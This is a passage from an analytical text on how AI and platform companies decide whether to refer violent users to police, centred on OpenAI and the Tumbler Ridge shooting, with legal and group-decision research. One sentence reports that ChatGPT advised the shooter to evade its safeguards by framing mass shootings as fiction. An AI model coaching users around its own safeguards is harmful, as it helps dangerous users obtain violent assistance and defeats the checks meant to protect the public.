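Laws can push in the same direction. Under a European Union regulation on terrorist content, platforms must comply with a removal order within one hour. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person it depicts. The act protects platforms from liability for mistaken removals made in good faith, but they risk enforcement action if they fail to comply. This reduces *F* and raises *M*, and the short deadline leaves less time to investigate.

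Some governments leave even less room for judgment. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company restricted more than 27 million pieces of content under local laws in the second half of 2025, although the content didn't break its own rules. A few countries legally require Meta to do this automatically and at scale. The total was over 84 million in the second half of 2024, and fell mainly because Meta's software blocked less in Indonesia.

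A company can apply opposite defaults to different users. When Meta's cross-check ran short of reviewers in 2022, the company generally left up flagged posts by listed celebrities but penalised ordinary users.

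## When to tell the police: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia over conversations about gun violence. Its staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided against it. Eight months later the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in the north of the province, and then killed herself.

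A company can restore a harmless post it removed, but it can't undo a police visit to an innocent person or a killing that a referral might have prevented.

### From the flag to the apology

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether Van Rootselaar had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account. But O'Leary wrote that, from what the reviewers could see at the time, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

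Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. The ban therefore did little to keep her off ChatGPT, and it did not alert anyone who could have found out whether she had a gun.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant. The Government of British Columbia counted 27 people wounded.

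After learning of the shooting, OpenAI employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to AJC's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). The Wall Street Journal then revealed that staff had discussed in June whether to alert the police. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not done so. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026).

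### Who wanted to call the police

O'Leary's letter leaves out the argument among the staff. The Journal reported that about a dozen employees took part in it and that management made the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The people suing OpenAI make stronger claims, which no court has tested:

| | OpenAI's account | The Wall Street Journal's reporting | The plaintiffs' allegations |
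|---|---|---|---|
| The flag | Software detected the account and sent it to human reviewers | Van Rootselaar had described gun violence over several days | Software flagged "gun violence activity and planning" |
| The review | Reviewers found a violation but no credible and imminent planning | About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP |
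| The decision | OpenAI banned the account without a referral | Management decided against a referral | The global affairs team overruled the investigators, and Altman approved |

The dozen employees who debated the case could have split six to six or eleven to one. The split matters because overruling a nearly unanimous team is more serious than settling a tie.

The plaintiffs' claims and the Journal's reporting are also not fully independent of each other. British Columbia's complaint relies partly on the Journal and partly on whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), so where the two match, the complaint may simply be repeating the newspaper.

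The claim about the global affairs team appeared in 30 lawsuits that survivors and witnesses filed on 2 September 2026. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist who leads the team and is responsible for OpenAI's public relations. Lehane is not a defendant, but Deidre Rushlow, a teacher at the school, alleges that he or someone under him made the decision. She alleges this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand.

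Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon said he oversees both the investigators and the legal department, and denied that political or public relations factors played any part.

Kwon firmly denied one version of the override to NPR, but didn't identify who made the decision or address whether the investigators had recommended a referral. If they had, someone else could have overruled them, including someone in Kwon's own part of the company. The investigators may also have disagreed among themselves, and a manager may have sided with the more cautious ones. Internal messages from June 2025 could probably settle the question, and the plaintiffs may obtain them if the lawsuits go ahead.

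### The threshold in 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the ban, describes the procedure at the time. A small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban their accounts. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It did not refer users at risk of suicide, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. TSPA, by contrast, lists imminent suicide among the usual reasons for a referral.

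After the shooting, OpenAI described its threshold for telling the police as an "imminent and credible" risk of serious physical harm to others. "Credible" excludes fantasies and jokes, and "imminent" excludes plans for the distant future. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, the reviewers who found no imminent attack in June 2025 were right, because the attack came eight months later. A reviewer could apply the threshold correctly and still not report someone who goes on to kill, which is a reason to question the threshold as well as the reviewers.

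Hindsight makes the case look easier than it was. Anyone who reads Van Rootselaar's conversations now knows what she did later, while the reviewers had to tell them apart from other users' conversations about guns. A fairer test would give reviewers her conversations mixed with similar ones from people who never hurt anyone, without telling them which were hers.

The reviewers may also have had reason to think she was writing fiction. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If she followed this advice before the ban, it helped make her case ambiguous.

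### Why staff might disagree about a referral

The complaints inside OpenAI went beyond one account. *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*, published by Wells in the Journal in May 2026, reports that some employees objected to how seldom the company told the police about users who described plans for violence. At a 2025 meeting, staff went through about ten test cases. Investigators wanted to refer more than the usual 15 to 30 cases a year, while lawyers stressed users' privacy and the harm a police visit can do. The article also contrasts a case in Tennessee that OpenAI referred with one in Texas that it didn't.

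A company can find out why its staff disagree about such a user by asking each of them, before they discuss the case, how likely an attack is. If two reviewers both say 5% but only one wants to call the police, they disagree about how bad it would be to report a harmless user compared with failing to report a dangerous one. If one says 30% and the other says 1%, they need better evidence or someone with more experience of such cases.

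O'Leary's letter gives users' privacy as a reason for caution, and police visits can do harm too. Most may involve only a few questions at the door, but officers who expect an armed killer can frighten, injure or shoot an innocent person. Users who are never reported can also be harmed, because someone with violent thoughts may stop confiding in a chatbot if their chats could be reported to the police, and lose whatever encouragement it gave them to seek help.

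But a company may also hold back to protect itself. Someone the police visit by mistake can complain or sue, and a reviewer can feel responsible for the visit, which is the kind of feeling behind omission bias. Before Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had much less reason to expect lawsuits over a warning it hadn't given.

### The revised threshold

O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible". Reviewers now consider that a user may be about to commit violence even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. The old approach apparently resembled oDesk's rulebook for Facebook, which counted the details in a threat.

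A checklist like oDesk's is fairly easy to apply consistently, but it misses people who plan an attack without describing it. Flexible criteria can catch more of these people. They also leave more to each reviewer's judgment, so OpenAI should expect its reviewers to disagree more often than before.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the levels of review as they stood in April. Software flags an account or conversation using classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and other tools. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation. A few cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using "structured criteria". If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

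Mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts helped OpenAI revise the criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts also help it assess difficult cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that the experts advise and the company decides. The company doesn't explain in the post who decides if an expert wants to call the police and an OpenAI lawyer doesn't.

OpenAI's public wording changed less than its practice. It still requires a risk to be "imminent and credible", but in 2025 it wrote that it "may" refer such cases and in 2026 that it does. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. Nearly the same wording can therefore lead to opposite decisions about the same conversations. But O'Leary's statement is weak evidence of how OpenAI applies the new protocol to an unknown user, since the company could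 hardly have told the Canadian government anything else two weeks after the killings.

In the letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago", which means before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force before the shooting, reviewing accounts banned earlier in 2025 would, by O'Leary's account, have led OpenAI to refer Van Rootselaar to the police. A company that lowers its threshold for referral can also apply the new one to recent cases, and this seems worth the effort for threats to life.

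OpenAI has also added options between a ban and a referral. In July 2026 it began notifying parents with linked accounts when it deactivated their teenager's account for violating its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seemed fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might temporarily pause the account if this kept happening. A message to a parent is less frightening than a police visit and may reach someone who knows where any guns are kept. But it only works if the family has linked accounts, and it could be a mistake if the parent is the intended victim.

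### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. As Bot Mutiny points out, the company gave no breakdown and no figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the revised criteria made. More flexible criteria should produce more referrals, but the number of dangerous conversations may also have grown.

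The count also doesn't show whether OpenAI now makes better decisions. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often the police found a weapon or a plan, how often they found nothing, and how many people OpenAI reviewed but didn't refer. OpenAI says its first safety report, due in early 2027, will include relevant data and anonymised examples for the second half of 2026. Examples alone would be of little use, since the company would naturally choose cases in which a referral helped.

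### How many referrals would be false

Planned attacks are rare, so even very good reviewers would make many false referrals. Suppose OpenAI's software flags 100,000 users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. If reviewers refer 90% of those 100 and 5% of the other 99,900 to the police, they refer 90 people who are planning attacks and 4,995 who are not, or about 55 false referrals for each true one. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published its error rates.

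A referred user in this example has less than a 2% chance of planning an attack. The referrals are still worthwhile under the threshold formula if missing an attacker is more than about 55 times as bad as reporting an innocent person. Many people would accept that ratio if the attack might kill eight people.

But referring a real attacker to the police doesn't always prevent the attack. If the police stopped only one in ten of the attackers OpenAI told them about, there would be about 555 false referrals for each attack prevented. That may still be worthwhile if nearly all the visits are short and polite, but it is harder to defend if officers arrive with guns drawn.

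A deeper investigation reduces the number of false referrals. Suppose a second review has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, and OpenAI refers only the users whom both reviews select:

| Flagged users planning an attack | False referrals per true one after one review | After two independent reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55 | 3 |
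| 1 in 10,000 | 555 | 31 |

The second review would miss some attackers, catching 81 of the original 100 instead of 90. It would also work this well only if the investigators had new information and didn't repeat the first reviewers' mistakes, as later reviewers at Meta did with the Argentine poem.

The top and bottom rows show why the software's settings matter as much as the reviewers' skill. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect potential violence. Lowering them would flag more attackers for review, but also many more harmless users, and the share of flagged users who were planning an attack would probably fall.

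### What threat assessment adds

Schools, police forces and other institutions use threat assessment to judge whether a particular person is moving towards violence. They distinguish making a threat from posing one, because many people who make threats never act on them, and some attackers never threaten their victims.

Much of the approach to preventing school shootings comes from a US Secret Service and Department of Education study of 37 attacks, *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (2002). Only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their targets beforehand, but in 81% of the attacks, at least one other person knew the attacker was thinking about or planning it. Researchers call this "leakage", and a conversation with a chatbot may be a new form of it.

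These findings support OpenAI's decision to stop looking for a stated target, means and time. They don't show how many people who talk about shootings go on to commit one, because the researchers started with attackers and looked backwards. A warning sign that appears in 81% of attacks can still be a false alarm nearly every time if thousands of harmless people show it too.

Some researchers have started with the threats instead. *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment* (2004), by Dewey Cornell and colleagues, describes a trial in 35 Virginia schools, where staff assessed 188 threats by students. About 70% were "transient", meaning the student spoke in anger or as a joke and the school could resolve the matter quickly. The rest were "substantive", and staff investigated further or took steps to protect the possible victims. As far as the schools knew, no student carried out a threat. The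 result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the assessments prevented any violence, since probably few or none of the students would have attacked anyone anyway.

The Virginia staff could talk to the student, the student's friends and the parents, and ask whether there was a gun at home, while OpenAI's reviewers have only the account to go on. When a reviewer calls a case "credible", that is therefore closer to saying it is worth checking than to finding that the person is dangerous, and the people who can check are mostly outside the company.

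A referral helps only if its recipient follows it up. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI that Nikolas Cruz, a 19-year-old in Florida, had guns and might shoot up a school. The FBI's tip line did not pass the warning to its Miami office, and less than six weeks later Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland. If AI companies send the police many more false referrals, the useful ones may become easier to miss. Reports of child abuse images, by contrast, go through a national clearinghouse before they reach the police.

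### What the law allows and requires

American law mostly lets a company decide whether to warn the police about a possible attack. The Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of users' messages but makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may, but doesn't have to, give messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

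OpenAI may not need this exception. In December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge hearing the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT. The ruling concerned whether to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations secret, so it doesn't settle whether the act applies to police referrals. But if the act doesn't apply, it couldn't have prevented OpenAI from calling the RCMP in June 2025, even without an emergency.

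Companies have less choice about reporting child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. It also lists 28 emergency government requests for data, but does not list the referrals OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires more. Under Article 18, a hosting service must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. This is a lower bar than "imminent and credible risk", because suspicion is enough and the danger need not be imminent. It is less clear whether the article covers private conversations with a chatbot, because lawmakers wrote it for services that store what users give them, such as social networks and file-sharing sites.

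### The therapist's duty

The lawsuits raise the question of whether OpenAI had a duty to warn even though no statute clearly required it to. The closest precedent comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in Berkeley, California, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go. Two months later he killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The state later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

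OpenAI argues that it does not have the same "special duty to warn" as a therapist, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). There are good arguments for this position. OpenAI's reviewers never met Van Rootselaar and had no clinical relationship with her. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients at a time, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. And under California's current rule, even a therapist might not have had to warn anyone if Van Rootselaar never identified a victim.

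On the other side, people tell ChatGPT things they might otherwise tell a therapist, and the company can learn of a danger that the victims can't see. OpenAI's investigators also examined this account specifically to decide whether to call the police. American courts sometimes hold that someone who takes on a protective task must do it with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to start.

A rule based only on that principle could make a company liable for mistakes in reviewing dangerous conversations, but not for failing to review them at all. The plaintiffs could avoid this awkward result by persuading the courts that chatbot companies have a duty to review conversations, but that is a much larger demand.

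Canadian law may matter too, because OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to reveal confidential information about a man who had described plans to murder sex workers in Vancouver. The court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger was imminent. It said a threat could be urgent without a particular time limit. On that reading, an attack eight months away might count as imminent if the threat were clear and serious enough. But the case was about when a professional may break confidentiality, and it did not create a duty for technology companies to do so.

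### The lawsuits

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, accusing them of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Thirty new cases in September brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby said OpenAI had caused the new lawsuits by walking away from mediation, which he called "inexcusable" and "disgraceful", according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

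British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in San Francisco on 21 September. It wants OpenAI to pay the province's costs after the attack, including rebuilding the school, and it wants a court order that would change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share Van Rootselaar's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

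The two sides disagree about where the cases should be heard. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, OpenAI told the court that the cases involve British Columbia's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there. Sharma answered that the company decided at its California headquarters in June 2025 not to report the threat. OpenAI's argument would shift attention from that decision to everyone who might have prevented the attack.

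On 3 December Judge Corley ordered the release of court filings that quote the conversations, with a few passages redacted, such as practical guidance on making weapons. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for secrecy, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. Corley also wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

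A few days later a fuller version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss the cases became public. The company had filed it weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

These figures help OpenAI defend the chatbot, but may not help it defend its decision not to call the police. If many of the refusals came before the ban, the reviewers had a long record of requests that ChatGPT had refused as too dangerous. If most came later, on the second account, they suggest that OpenAI's software had many chances to detect her again. The released conversations should help establish when the refusals occurred.

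OpenAI takes a similar position in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Lack of knowledge is harder to argue in the Tumbler Ridge cases because OpenAI's staff had read Van Rootselaar's conversations and discussed what she might do.

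### Other companies and proposed rules

Google's and Meta's public rules are vaguer than OpenAI's. Google says it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent death or serious physical harm, and its examples include school shootings and suicide prevention. Meta says it works with law enforcement when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Neither statement requires the danger to be "imminent," and both leave the company a lot of discretion.

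In June 2026, thirty-five Members of Congress (2026) asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, for their policies on notifying the police or mental health organisations when a user plans to harm someone. They also raised the case of Jonathan Gavalas. They say Google's chatbot Gemini sent him on violent missions and then told him to kill himself. OpenAI's 2025 policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, but it might not have excluded Gavalas, because the members say one of the missions involved causing a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport, which could have harmed other people.

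Eby has called for a national threshold at which AI companies in Canada must alert the authorities. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, told OpenAI in February that if the company didn't make changes quickly, the government would. OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to work with the government on its referral criteria. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that such incidents show the danger of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

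A legal threshold would at least stop each company from deciding for itself how much weight to give a missed attack, but lawmakers would still have to weigh missed attacks against false reports. If the law punished companies for missed threats and never for false reports, a company's safest policy would be to report almost everyone its software flagged. In the earlier example, the police would then have to do the reviewing, with 999 false reports for each true one.

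## How groups decide when their members disagree

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report Jesse Van Rootselaar to the police, but the public has no record of what they said to each other. Trust and safety meetings are nearly always private, so most of what we know about such discussions comes from laboratory experiments, a space shuttle launch, ethics boards, appeal courts and breast cancer clinics. None of these closely resembles a content review team, and some are more useful than others.

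### Facts that only one person knows

A company usually calls a meeting about a hard case because different people know different things about it. An investigator has read the account, a regional specialist understands the slang, and a lawyer knows what the police can do with a report. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups combine such facts.

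Students in groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of each. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, the researchers divided the facts among the members so that A looked worse than he was. In one version, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Together, the four members still had every fact. Researchers now call this arrangement a hidden profile.

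When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose candidate A, but only 18% did when the facts were split among members. In the version described above, discussion made things slightly worse, raising support for B from 61% to 75%. The few groups that chose A despite the split all had at least two members who had favoured him from the start.

Groups discuss shared facts more than unshared ones partly because more people can bring them up. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four members know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), which reports a similar experiment with three-person groups, found that the amount of unshared information discussed affected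 the quality of the decision, but the amount of shared information did not.

The same thing could easily happen with the town hall post. Suppose three people all know that the user often jokes and has never broken a rule. One of them has also seen the photographs of the back doors, another knows that the user recently lost a dispute with the council, and the third has noticed a deleted post about petrol. Each person has two reassuring facts and one worrying one, so each thinks the post is probably a joke. If they start their meeting by giving their opinions in turn, they may quickly agree and never learn that they had three worrying facts between them.

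It would be better to ask group members for facts before opinions. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned the other members' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed. A company can still ask each person for a private estimate beforehand, as long as nobody reads the estimates out until the members have shared the facts.

Using a team whose members know each other may also help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the suspect in a crime. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups containing people who knew each other did best when the clues were split among the members. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while the other groups pooled what they knew.

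The researchers built a best answer into each of these experiments. The results are a good guide to cases like the Argentine poem, where the missing images settled the matter, but are much less useful for conflicts of values, such as the one over Hun Sen's speech.

### Whether disagreement helps

Stasser and Titus expected groups with two opposing factions to share more information, but those groups did no better. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tried again with a stronger design. Participants had to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The researchers asked for each person's preference first, then used the answers to put together 135 groups of three:

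| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

The second row is surprising because everyone in those groups started out wrong. They apparently did better because they were wrong in different ways and had to argue about it. Groups with any disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for the groups that agreed. In one of the agreeing groups, the members said whom they preferred and chose him without mentioning any facts.

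Groups whose members were wrong in different ways succeeded in 12 of 46 cases, against 2 of 28 for groups whose members were wrong in the same way. That difference only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and the researchers couldn't assign people entirely at random because they had to work with the preferences people had. There is much stronger evidence that groups benefit from having someone in the room who prefers the right answer. If reviewers split on a case, a company should therefore want reviewers from both sides at the meeting, not only a manager who has read a summary.

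### How discussion makes opinions more extreme

People who lean the same way before a discussion often lean further that way afterwards, which psychologists call group polarization. One explanation, which Stasser and Titus take from the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, is that members hear new arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose there are seven arguments for removing a post and four against, all equally good. Each of three reviewers knows five of the arguments for removal and all four against, so each slightly favours removal. If together they know all seven arguments for removal and share them, each then knows seven for and four against, and favours removal more strongly.

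In this example the reviewers are right to become more confident, because they have learned something. The shift would be harder to justify if they were only trying to fit in, or if none of them knew the arguments for the other side.

In *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman had more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service form over 500 mock juries and decide how severely to punish companies that had injured someone. Discussion made juries more lenient when their members had individually favoured a mild punishment, and harsher when they had favoured a severe one. But when juries set awards in dollars, they usually chose more than their median juror had favoured before discussion, whichever way the jurors had leaned. The researchers suspected that arguments for a higher award were easier to make.

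A meeting of investigators who have all read about past shootings could move towards calling the police, and a meeting of privacy lawyers could move the other way. This is an extrapolation from mock jurors, who meet once and have no rulebook, whereas a policy team works together for years. A company could easily check for such a shift by comparing members' private estimates from before the meeting with the group's conclusion. If the estimates averaged 20% and the group settled on 5%, someone should be able to name the fact that changed members' minds.

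### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

When everyone agrees, a company can appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this is a poor substitute for someone who sincerely disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Some participants believed one of these people sincerely disagreed with them, while others knew the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference between the groups had to come from whether participants thought the dissenter was sincere.

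When the participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to come up with further support for their original view. In a second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and graded the solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate they tried, including one whose real opinion matched the role. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with somebody who is pretending.

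Unlike those two experiments, *Uncovering hidden profiles* measured whether groups reached the right decision. It found that groups with a devil's advocate decided better than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal friction. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews with similar conclusions, but note that the structure of the exercise may have helped more than the dissent.

These findings are compatible, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic but worse than someone who actually disagrees. When reviewers are split, a trust and safety team already has such a person. Appointing a critic makes more sense when everyone agrees and a mistake would have serious consequences.

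### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the freezing weather forecast for the launch would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. NASA launched anyway, a joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

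The engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Their evidence had a visible weakness, since hot gas had leaked past the seals on that launch but also on one at 75°F, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The statistician Edward Tufte later argued that showing every flight, including those with no damage, would have made the danger of cold much clearer.

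Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident that NASA had found the recommendation unacceptable and had asked for more data to show that temperature made the problem worse than Thiokol had previously said. Normally a contractor had to satisfy NASA that its rocket was ready to fly. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

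Before the Challenger launch, NASA had in effect reversed its default rule from "don't launch if unsure" to "launch if unsure". The engineers couldn't prove that the seals would fail, and they shouldn't have had to. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the full flight record to estimate that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure. That is well short of proof, but it is an excellent reason to delay a launch. OpenAI's 2025 rule that reviewers must find an imminent threat before the company calls the police also put the burden of proof on the people who see a danger.

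Thiokol then asked for a private break from the conference call. According to engineer Roger Boisjoly's account, reported by the Online Ethics Center, general manager Jerry Mason pressed for the launch. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the senior managers reversed the recommendation without seeking the engineers' agreement. When the call resumed, a NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

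The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision to launch Challenger didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against it in writing, or that Thiokol's engineers were still opposed. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. We can't be sure of that, but they never had the chance to consider the objection, because the recommendation looked unanimous by the time it reached them.

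The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined earlier shuttle flights in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The design did not allow for any damage to the seals, so the first damage was a surprise. Engineers studied it, decided it was tolerable and approved the next flight. When that flight returned safely, they had a reason to tolerate slightly more damage the next time. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, most people followed NASA's procedures throughout, and the engineers' argument on the night before the launch failed partly because it didn't meet the standard of evidence they all shared.

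The Presidential Commission's earlier account of the same history was harsher. It said NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. It also said NASA played down the problem in briefings. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, says this reading, which blames managers and poor communication, has dominated discussion of the accident.

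Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, criticised Vaughan for explaining the decision by culture rather than power. The engineers had objected, and managers with an important customer had overruled them. The record partly supports this criticism, because Boisjoly had warned his superiors of a catastrophe six months earlier, so at least one person had not come to see the damage as normal. But Vaughan's account explains why the same engineers had approved earlier flights with damaged seals, and Perrow's doesn't. Years of precedent probably made their objection look weak, and the managers then had the authority to dismiss it.

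Trust and safety teams are at risk of the same drift. Each time a company bans a user who talks about violence, doesn't call the police, and hears nothing more, the next similar user looks safer. That inference is often correct, because most people who talk about violence never commit any, so the mistakes are harder to notice. Challenger is only one case, though, and we remember it because it ended in disaster. Launches where managers overruled worried engineers and the shuttle returned safely have received much less attention.

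### How ethics boards reach agreement

Ethics boards are closer to ordinary policy work, because they apply general rules to a steady stream of cases and often can't say what the right answer is. In the United States, most universities and hospitals have a board that must approve research on human subjects. Laura Stark, a sociologist and historian, sat in on board meetings and interviewed board chairs for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012).

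Stark found that board members relied heavily on what she called local precedents. Once a board had decided how to handle a kind of study, it handled later studies the same way if they seemed similar. This saved time and kept the board's own decisions consistent. But two boards with different early cases could apply the same federal rules differently for years, and each would think its own practice was normal.

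In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported submitting one low-risk study to the review boards of 43 clinics for US military veterans. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The experiment doesn't show whether precedent caused these differences, but it does show that agreement within each board is little evidence that the boards agree with each other.

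Content moderators also develop local precedents, such as the Phoenix team leader's test for pictures of choking and the Cognizant team's habit of allowing any joke about XXXTentacion. A company can fix this more easily than the ethics boards can, because it can write one rule for all its offices, provided that people at headquarters learn about the local precedents.

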